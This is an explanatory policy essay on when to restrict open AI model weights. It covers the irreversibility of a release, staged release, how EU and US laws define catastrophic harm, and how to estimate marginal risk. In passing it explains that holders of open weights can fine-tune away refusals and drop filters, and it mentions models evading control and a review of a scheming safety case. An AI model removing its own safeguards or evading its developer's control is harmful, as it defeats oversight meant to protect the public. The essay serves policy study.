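# When to restrict the open release of AI model weights: the harms that count and the evidence required

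## What open weights are and why a release cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat window or a paid connection for programmers. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's strongest models are closed, while Meta's Llama models and the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models are open-weight. Researchers, companies and governments have argued since at least 2019 over whether some models are too dangerous to release with open weights. The decision is hard because a developer cannot take back a model's parameters after publishing them.

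### What a developer publishes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple, connected computing units. Its weights, often called parameters, are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. The trained model's abilities are all stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights file and a program to run it has the model.

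Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its file is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would fit on a portable hard drive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file afterwards costs almost nothing. Most of what people hope for and fear from open weights comes from this difference in cost.

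Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of extra data to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the original training. Developers use it to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but a stranger who holds the weights can use it to train the model to comply with those requests.

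Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. Because it requires only the stronger model's answers, not its weights, a company can distil a closed model by sending it many questions through its ordinary interface. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model this way, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). If the accusation is right, some of a closed model's ability can reappear in a model that anyone may download, even when the original weights stay private.

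Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights and withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot see what went into it or rebuild it. Many licences also carry conditions. For Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, Moonshot required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Such conditions constrain companies with lawyers, but a person who means to commit fraud will ignore them, so the risk of misuse depends much more on whether people can download the weights than on the licence.

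### Five properties, and the safeguards they remove

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five properties that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to monitor what people do with the model, and no way to withdraw it. The 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models, and they gave the benefits of openness as much space as the risks. People with other priorities also accept the list. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, starts from the same five properties and argues that developers should describe their likely attackers in detail before they publish anything. Each property weakens or removes a safeguard against misuse that the developer of a closed model can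 apply.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the checks on who uses it. The developer of a closed model can make people register, ask them for identification and ban those who abuse the service. The developer of an open-weight model can try to limit downloads to approved users, but Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, as an example of how hard such limits are to enforce. Users still need money and skill to run a large model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the servers are included. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill a dozen of the larger H200 chips, at roughly $32,000 each. But people can rent such machines, and small models run on a personal computer. The expense is more likely to deter a casual user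 than a criminal group with a budget.

Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, but the greater customizability of open models lets users fine-tune those refusals away. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning through their interfaces, and Kapoor and colleagues note similar problems there, though the developer decides which methods to allow. The most durable protection is to remove harmful material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

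In a closed service, separate programs called filters inspect what users ask and what the model answers, and block some of both. These filters run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on a private machine can leave them out. Running the model privately also lets a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential records to anyone, and there is no technical way to give a hospital this privacy while denying it to a fraudster.

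The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, for a related reason. People run open-weight models on their own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, or through companies that specialize in hosting models, and by default the developer observes none of this use. A specialist host at least knows which models its customers run and could cooperate with the developer, but nobody monitors use on private hardware. This lets abuse continue and makes it harder to document. The developer of a closed model can search its logs and publish what it finds, but it would have no logs to search for a model on a user's own server. A shortage of recorded harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones.

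Closed models also have imperfect safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still often get around the safeguards on AI models. The developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model must rely on whatever it built into the weights before release.

### No recall

Two events in the summer of 2026 illustrate how a developer can withdraw a closed model but not released weights. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 27 July, Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the best-known site for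 sharing models (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

Suppose Moonshot had discovered a grave flaw in K3 the following day. It could have deleted its own page and asked Hugging Face and other sites to delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues think such removals hinder casual users. But removals do not affect copies on private disks, which their owners can still keep, change or pass on directly. Moonshot also could not have fixed the model for everyone at once, as a closed developer can. It could have released a corrected version, but people could have chosen not to use it, and products already built on the first version would have kept the flaw.

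Even companies that defend open models accept that a release cannot be undone. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter in which technology companies defended open models in July 2026, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The companies disagree with more cautious people about what follows from this. A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it the next month, but one that wrongly publishes a model cannot take it back. This is some reason to wait when the danger is unclear, though not an overwhelming one. Waiting has drawbacks too, and although a released model remains available indefinitely, its danger fades as defenders patch their systems and newer models overtake it.

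### Between closed and open

Developers can release a model in several ways, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table draws on a similar scale used by Bengio and colleagues.

| Kind of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
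| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Filter, monitor, ban, update, withdraw | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface | Connect the model to their own software | The same | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, within set limits | The same | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Download, alter, run and copy the model | Nothing about copies already made | DeepSeek R1 |
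| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained the model | Nothing about copies already made | BLOOM |

Between the fourth row and the fifth, the developer loses every form of control in the third column at once. This is why Zhang treats that line as the critical one, and why debates about the whole scale often narrow to whether to publish weights.

A developer can also move along the scale over time through staged release, which gives access to growing groups of users before, or instead of, publishing the weights. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages by size as well as by audience. OpenAI first published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the others for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.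 Four research institutions, working under legal agreements or through a secure interface, studied possible misuse, bias and ways to detect the model's text. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI spent the interval watching online forums for signs of abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's own account, reported some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and no evidence that anyone had gone beyond talk. It also acknowledged that the company could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, students outside the company had replicated the model and one group had published its version, so withholding the original gave less and less protection. The episode showed that a delay can give researchers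 time and that rivals may cut the delay short. It is weaker evidence about danger, because the fact that few people abused this model tells us little about Kimi K3, which has about 1,900 times as many parameters.

A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

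### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For years closed models were well ahead, and a government worried about the most capable systems could mostly leave open weights alone. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated the lead at less than a year. In September Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, listed four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. Kimi K3 drew the strongest reaction in Washington. Moonshot launched it on 16 July, eleven days before publishing the weights, and it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models. On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several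 such steps in 2025, including a trade blacklisting of Chinese laboratories and a rule making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, but colleagues who disliked regulation had blocked them all. Some of those colleagues had since left. The Chinese government was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI that would cover open weights, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

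The industry then split, and not only by whether companies publish weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed the open letter against restrictions after first abstaining. Anthropic did not sign, saying that it wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models and no ban. These companies have commercial interests in the outcome, since Nvidia, a leading signatory, sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The government, meanwhile, backed away from the broadest measures. Its August framework for testing advanced models before release states that it does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November, officials were considering a milder requirement that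 American companies publicly disclose when they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

Anyone who still wants to restrict the release of weights has to answer three questions. The first is which harms count, since a model may injure one person or damage something a whole society depends on. The second is what evidence is enough. A government that waits for proven harm will act after the weights have spread, but one that acts on a forecast may suppress something harmless and useful. The third is how to measure the marginal risk of a release before the weights are public. Marginal risk is the harm a release would make possible beyond what people can already do with the models and tools they have.

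## Which harms count as societal

Almost every useful tool injures somebody, so a government that restricted AI models for any injury would have to restrict every model, including closed ones. The case for limiting open weights therefore rests on harms that reach well beyond a single victim. In *Beyond the Individual*, a legal study of AI's effects, Smuha (2021) distinguished individual, collective and societal harm, and argued that policymakers often overlook societal harm.

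LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023) quotes Smuha's definition of harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". If the state wrongly prosecutes a man because of a biased face-recognition system, he suffers an individual harm. If the system makes the same mistake about many people with his skin colour, they suffer a collective harm, which is roughly the sum of the individual ones. Societal harm goes beyond that sum. If such prosecutions erode the rule of law, they also harm people the system never misidentified.

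Under this scheme, an attack that kills two hundred people is only a sum of individual harms, yet most people would call it a harm to society, and every law discussed below would treat it as grave enough to qualify. A workable definition is that a harm is societal if it is serious and either damages a system that many people depend on or injures so many people that police, courts and hospitals cannot deal with the cases one at a time. A father who loses his savings to a scammer who cloned his daughter's voice has suffered a grave harm but not a societal one, because the police and his bank can handle it as a single crime.

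The word "wrongful" in Smuha's definition excludes harm to competitors. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Investors lost money, but nobody had wronged them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explicitly excludes a fall in the value of shares from damage to property. This matters when a model has contributed to an attack or a serious crime, because a fall in the victim's share price cannot push the damage over the law's threshold.

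Offence also doesn't count as a societal harm, but for a different reason. A crude fake picture of a president may disgust millions of people without setting back any of their interests. If the picture shows the president announcing a bank closure and people rush to withdraw their money, the bank run is a harm, but it would be the same harm if the picture offended no one.

### Five tests

Severity and the number of people affected are the easiest tests to put into figures, but the figures are somewhat arbitrary, because nobody has shown that an event changes in nature at 50 victims or at 100. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers had to make up a definition of "severe harm" because the Google DeepMind safety argument they were examining relied on the term without defining it. They looked at New York's law, which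 starts at 50 people, and at the scale of Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which reserves "severe" for 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic impact. They settled on more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or a billion in economic impact. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill, also starts at 100 people.

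A fixed cut-off also ignores probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for misuse, which in the simplest case is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of a $2 billion loss and a 40 percent chance of a $50 million loss both come to $20 million, though only the first could exceed a billion-dollar cut-off. Expected harm lets analysts compare rare disasters with smaller, more likely harms, provided they can estimate the probabilities.

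A third test is whether people can undo the harm. Engineers can restore a power supply, but they cannot bring back a patient who died while it was off. Whether a harm can be undone is separate from whether a release can be, but the two interact. Once attackers have a model's weights, they can use them after each repair, so even a harm that takes a day to fix can recur until someone removes the underlying weakness.

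Damage to a shared system best distinguishes societal harm from a large number of private losses. Electricity, payments, hospital networks and elections all serve people who never deal with one another, and a failure in one can bring down others. For example, a power cut stops pumps, and shops close when card payments fail. An attacker can also do much more damage per hour of work by attacking such a system than by robbing people individually.

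The last test is whether openness contributed to the harm. Even a severe, widespread and permanent harm gives no reason to restrict weights if the culprit used a closed model or could have caused the harm as easily with a search engine. Openness contributed if the culprit relied on something that open weights allow and a closed service would have stopped, such as training away a model's refusals or continuing after a ban. This test determines whether a harm belongs in an argument about releasing weights, not whether it is societal.

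### How lawmakers draw the line

European and American lawmakers have defined the harms that concern them quite differently. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and defines it in Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reproduces. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that companies build on a model. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

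The Code, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns this broad wording into lists. Companies that sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence, including attacks on critical infrastructure; and "harmful manipulation". They must also list further risks from a long set of examples, such as damage to democratic processes, false content and sexual images made without consent. The Code gives six traits that make a risk more systemic, including whether it develops quickly, can set off chain reactions, is hard to reverse, or can let a few people cause disproportionate damage.

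Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds the European definition so open-ended that companies end up deciding what it covers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds it too narrow, because a risk to political life need not have much effect on a market. The same paper identifies a "moving target problem". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the definition when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before. This matters particularly for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones and stay in circulation.

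California took the other route with SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025. The statute, in the text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

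- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York has since copied this definition almost word for word. The first version of its RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

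The phrase about human oversight greatly narrows SB 53. Suppose a criminal downloads a model, asks it how to break into a water company's control system, and directs each step of the attack himself. Because a human supervised the model, SB 53 on its plain wording does not cover the attack, however many people it injures, unless it involves one of the listed weapons. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the bill's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model conducted the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. The bill defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems whose failure would gravely weaken the state's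 security, economy, public health or safety. It counted a series of attacks as well as a single one, and it also covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

| Text | Term | Minimum size | Attacks on infrastructure | Damage to public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | Systemic risk | No figure | Covered | Covered when it amounts to large-scale manipulation; false content is an example to consider |
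| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Covered mainly when the model acts without human oversight | Left out, apart from fraud or extortion on that scale without human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | The same | The same | The same |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | Covered, including precise instructions | Not named; the catch-all might have reached an extreme case |

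Weapons of mass destruction come first in the American definitions and in the Code's list of four. Biological weapons attract most of the attention because they meet nearly every test. A single attack could kill thousands of people, the harm could not be undone, and the infection would spread without further effort by the attacker. A small group with the right knowledge could carry out such an attack, and a model might supply that knowledge. The politics are also easier, since treaties already ban these weapons and nobody defends a right to make them. Their place at the head of the lists reflects how well the threat fits the way lawmakers count harm. It is little evidence of how likely an attack is, or of how the threat would rank in a fair comparison with other dangers.

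Attacks on networks and infrastructure fit the same pattern fairly well, because they happen at a particular time and leave damage that an insurer could price. Damage to public information fits it badly, and the European and American definitions differ most on this kind of harm.

### Should false and manipulative content count?

There are defensible reasons for leaving out harm to democracy. Carey observes that AI in critical infrastructure poses tangible threats that can therefore be quantified, whereas threats to democracy are abstract and diffuse. A developer can estimate whether its model helps someone disable a pump but can hardly calculate the damage to a country's politics. If nobody can measure compliance with a duty, it is likely to lead to empty paperwork or arbitrary enforcement. Lawmakers may also prefer narrower laws. Newsom noted in his veto message, KQED reported, that he had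 approved more than a dozen other bills on specific AI risks, including harm to democracy.

Free speech is the weightier objection. Much false speech is lawful. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who lied about winning a military medal, the US Supreme Court declined to exclude false statements as a class from constitutional protection. An official who could restrict a model for its ability to write falsehoods would have to decide what is false, and would be tempted to misuse that power when the statements concerned the government. The same model also writes satire, campaign leaflets and dissident pamphlets, so restricting it would affect speakers who have done nothing wrong.

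The argument for counting false information as a societal harm is that people need reliable information, much as they need clean water. A convincing false evacuation order can kill people, and an election decided by deception cannot easily be held again. Excluding such harms because they are hard to count would bias the assessment toward harms that are easy to count. Limiting the release of weights also differs from censorship in that it punishes no particular statement and leaves people free to write the same words by other means. This only partly answers the censorship objection, because a government can also suppress speech by controlling the tools used to produce it.

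The Code's "harmful manipulation" is a reasonable attempt at a compromise, though the harm remains difficult to measure. It covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with much at stake. The Code gives particular weight to influence that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect. The emphasis is on method and scale, so a covert campaign using ten thousand fake citizens would count even if some of its messages were true, but one person sincerely posting nonsense under their own name would not. The Code also lists freedom of expression among the things that AI may endanger, so a company that follows it has to consider threats to free expression as well as manipulation.

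### Four hard cases

A three-day blackout in a city after an attack on its grid is a societal harm on any sensible view. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, mentions a chain reaction that "could affect up to an entire city". Yet the blackout might fail California's test. If forty people died or were seriously injured and shops lost $2 billion in trade, a court would have to decide whether lost trade is "damage to, or loss of, property", and whether a human supervised the attack. SB 1047 referred only to "damage", so $2 billion would have been more than enough. Duration also matters, because a twenty-minute blackout is only a nuisance, and one that power companies also cause without an attack.

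A campaign that leaves a million people each slightly misled does societal harm when their errors push a shared decision in the same direction and the system is finely balanced. If a false story reaches a million voters and moves one in a hundred from one candidate to the other, 10,000 votes change sides and the margin shifts by 20,000. That can decide a close election, although no single voter was much deceived. The same campaign may therefore do grave damage in one year and almost none in the next. Nothing much follows if a million people hold slightly wrong beliefs about vitamins, some in one direction and some in another. This test is better than multiplying a tiny harm by a million. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a mathematical treatment of the concept, warns that simple addition assumes one person's unit of harm is equal to anyone else's. It also counts an outcome as harmful only if it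 is worse than some default, so the campaign has not harmed people who would have believed the same thing anyway.

Sexual deepfakes, fake images that show real people naked or in sexual acts, raise the opposite difficulty, because each victim may suffer severely but thousands of victims do not necessarily add up to a damaged system. Smuha's scheme would probably class this as collective harm, since most victims are women and girls. Under the broader definition it is still societal if there are more cases than police, schools and courts can handle, or if women leave politics or journalism to avoid it, since either would damage a shared system. The laws cover it poorly. Thousands of separate abuses do not count as a single incident under SB 53. The Code names such images among its examples, but it requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, and a small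 image generator that runs on a home computer is not one of them. The link to openness is unusually direct, because a person who runs the generator privately can leave out its filters. It would be hard to defend counting a blackout as societal harm while excluding sexual deepfakes.

A slow fall in public trust is the hardest case. Almost everyone depends on being able to believe a doctor, a newspaper or an election official, and trust takes years to rebuild, so the potential harm is as societal as any. But the fall happens at no particular time, and nobody is obviously responsible for it. Smuha, in passages collected in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), notes that societal harm often appears only in the long run, as many acts accumulate, and that the delay obscures its cause. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, compares harm from many unconnected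 developers to a tragedy of the commons, in which each contributes a little and nobody is uniquely accountable. California and New York exclude such harm by requiring a single incident. EU rules also miss much of it, according to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks*, because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, while lawful systems can also produce the cumulative effects.

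A government should still take the decline seriously, and it could respond with support for journalism or better ways to prove where a picture came from. But the decline is a weak reason to restrict open weights until someone can separate the effect of open models from what closed models, social media and politicians cause without them.

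## Marginal risk: how much harm the release itself adds

It is difficult to separate the effect of open models from other causes for any harm, including a decline in public trust. A fraudster who wrote his emails with an open-weight model might have written the same ones by hand or with a closed chatbot. Marginal risk includes only the risk that the release adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, recorded a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk should be the measure for judging openness. People still disagree about what to compare a release with, and about whether a long series of small increases in risk is acceptable.

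### The formula

To calculate marginal risk, an analyst takes the expected harm with the release, subtracts the expected harm without it, and adds up the differences for every threat that the release might affect:

**ΔR = Σᵢ [ pᵢ(release) × hᵢ(release) − pᵢ(baseline) × hᵢ(baseline) ]**

ΔR is the marginal risk, and Σ means the sum over all threats i, such as email fraud or an attack on a power grid. The term p is the expected number of times the harm occurs in a set period, such as a year. For a rare event, this is nearly the same as its probability. The term h is the average damage each time, in money, lives or some other unit. The baseline is the world without the release, including whatever tools and models people would use instead.

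The table applies the formula to three threats in one country over one year. The figures are invented.

| Threat | Expected harm without the release | Expected harm with the release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City blackout | 0.1% chance × $2 billion = $2 million | 0.15% chance × $2 billion = $3 million | +$1 million |
| Email fraud | 10,000 cases × $500 = $5 million | 10,400 cases × $500 = $5.2 million | +$0.2 million |
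| Ransomware in hospitals | 4 attacks × $1 million = $4 million | 3.7 attacks × $1 million = $3.7 million | −$0.3 million |
| All three | $11 million | $11.9 million | +$0.9 million |

Marginal risk can be negative, as with the ransomware figure, which falls because hospitals might use the model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals exploit them. The blackout accounts for most of the increase, although its probability rises by only 0.05 percentage points, and it is the figure analysts know least about. If the release raised that probability to 0.3 percent instead of 0.15, the total would be $3.9 million, more than four times as much.

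*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, notes that risk may also change with the conditions in which people use a system. For example, the same weights could add a lot of harm at first and very little months later, once defenders have adapted.

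Analysts can rarely fill in the whole formula. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) says that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because a comparison can be informative even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. Researchers can measure uplift, for example, by giving the same task to people with and without a model. To turn uplift into expected harm, they also need to know how many people would attempt the crime, what else might stop them and how defenders would respond.

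### Six steps, and how earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for gathering this information, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what method.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
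3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Present evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, with new measures or changes to old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 give the baseline half of the formula, and steps 4 and 5 the other half. The last step shows how much to trust the answer.

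Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. On step 4, which matters most, they found no evidence of marginal risk in the studies of spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and partial evidence in those of voice-cloning scams and sexual deepfakes. Only one study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on images of child sexual abuse, met the standard in full. As a baseline, it found that less than 1 percent of such material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also described the legal and technical defences, traced most of the computer-generated images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion models, and explained why watermarks on those models' images had failed.

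A gap in a study does not show that the marginal risk is zero. Kapoor and colleagues noted that incomplete studies were not necessarily flawed, since some had never set out to compare open models with anything. They also chose only one study per threat and did the scoring themselves. The studies date from 2019 to 2023, so their scores are little guide to what 2026 models can do. But researchers have not closed the gap since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools and closed models. One co-author of the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes leading open-weight models.

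When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps, they reached opposite conclusions about two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual deepfakes. People had used Photoshop and face-swapping programs for years, but open models let non-experts make such images of a particular person, and effective defences seemed hard to build. Asking only whether open models are dangerous would have missed this difference. In judging the risk from software flaws, they explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved, so that judgement needs rechecking with each generation of models.

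As its designers acknowledge, the procedure also does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of. Even a complete assessment would therefore not be enough to decide whether to publish a model.

### A worked example: spear-phishing

Spear-phishing is email fraud in which the criminal tailors each message to its victim, perhaps by mentioning a colleague or a recent purchase. The seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues scored include Hazell's 2023 study of how language models could scale up this crime. Spear-phishing makes a good example because it is common and its steps are easy to follow. The numbers below are again invented.

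Hazell clearly identified the threat from criminals with little skill who plan an email campaign and leave the writing to a language model, and gave examples of successful scams but no broader estimate of the damage. Measuring the harm that open models add requires an estimate of the harm that already occurs without them. Suppose that criminals in one country send a million tailored emails a year without any help from open models, that filters stop 90 percent of them, and that one in every thousand delivered emails costs its victim $5,000. Then 100,000 emails are delivered each year, and 100 victims lose a total of $500,000.

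The 90 percent figure represents the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues note that filters in email services and operating systems can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model's fluent emails may therefore still be blocked. Hazell discussed some defences but did not analyse how well these filters work.

Now suppose that a developer releases an open-weight model and criminals send two million emails instead of one million. If nothing else changes, there are 200 victims and the loss is $1 million, so the marginal risk is $500,000. An assessment especially needs evidence that more emails would produce more victims. If the gangs are short of bank accounts for moving stolen money, rather than writers, doubling the emails may add little harm. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar gap in Musser's 2023 study of disinformation. Musser showed that language models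 make propaganda cheaper to write but did not count the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that platforms try to detect, which is probably larger. Assuming that victims increase in proportion to emails can also understate the harm. If the model also makes the emails more convincing, and one in 500 succeeds, the loss reaches $2 million.

New defences could cancel the increase. If email companies respond with filters that stop 95 percent of messages, only 100,000 of the two million get through, and the loss returns to $500,000. The companies could use the new model to build these filters. But criminals can test their emails against filters before sending them, so the improvement might not last.

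The final step is to identify which of these numbers are guesses. In this example, the marginal risk ranges from nothing to $1.5 million for the same model. The most important unknowns are how many more emails criminals would send, whether writing was what limited them, and how quickly filters would improve. Hazell did not state the corresponding assumptions, such as that existing defences would fail. An honest assessor would report the range and say which measurement would narrow it most.

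### The choice of baseline

The baseline in the example was a world in which criminals wrote their own emails. They now have other options, and the marginal risk depends heavily on which ones the analyst counts. The next table keeps the expected loss with the release at $1 million and changes only the baseline.

| What criminals would use otherwise | Emails without the release | Expected loss without the release | Marginal risk |
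|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and their own writing | 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Closed models with working safeguards | 1,200,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Closed models that they misuse anyway | 1,800,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Open models already published | 1,950,000 | $975,000 | $25,000 |

The marginal risk in the first row is twenty times that in the last. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the new model and still disagree about whether to release it, because one compared it with web search and the other with its predecessors.

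A comparison with web search shows how much language models in general have added to a crime. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of uplift in biological and cyber misuse typically make this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. It is a poor guide to the effect of a single release when criminals already have other models. To estimate what withholding the weights would prevent, a developer should use the last three rows, combined to match the options criminals actually have.

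The second and third rows differ in how well safeguards on closed models work. Criminals can get around safeguards, or misuse a model in ways that are hard for its developer to recognise. Kapoor and colleagues gave the same flawed code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and to Llama 2, an open one, and both identified the security flaw. A programmer repairing the code and a criminal planning to exploit it could ask the same question, so the closed model's developer would have trouble telling them apart.

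But a baseline of misused closed models can change after the release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026. Suppose that criminals already misuse closed models, and a developer estimates losses of $900,000 without its release and $1 million with it. The developer publishes the weights because the marginal risk is only $100,000. If the closed developers then repair their safeguards and the loss without the release falls to $600,000, the marginal risk rises to $400,000, and nobody can recall the weights. A careful assessment would therefore include an estimate of how long criminals will be able to keep misusing the closed models.

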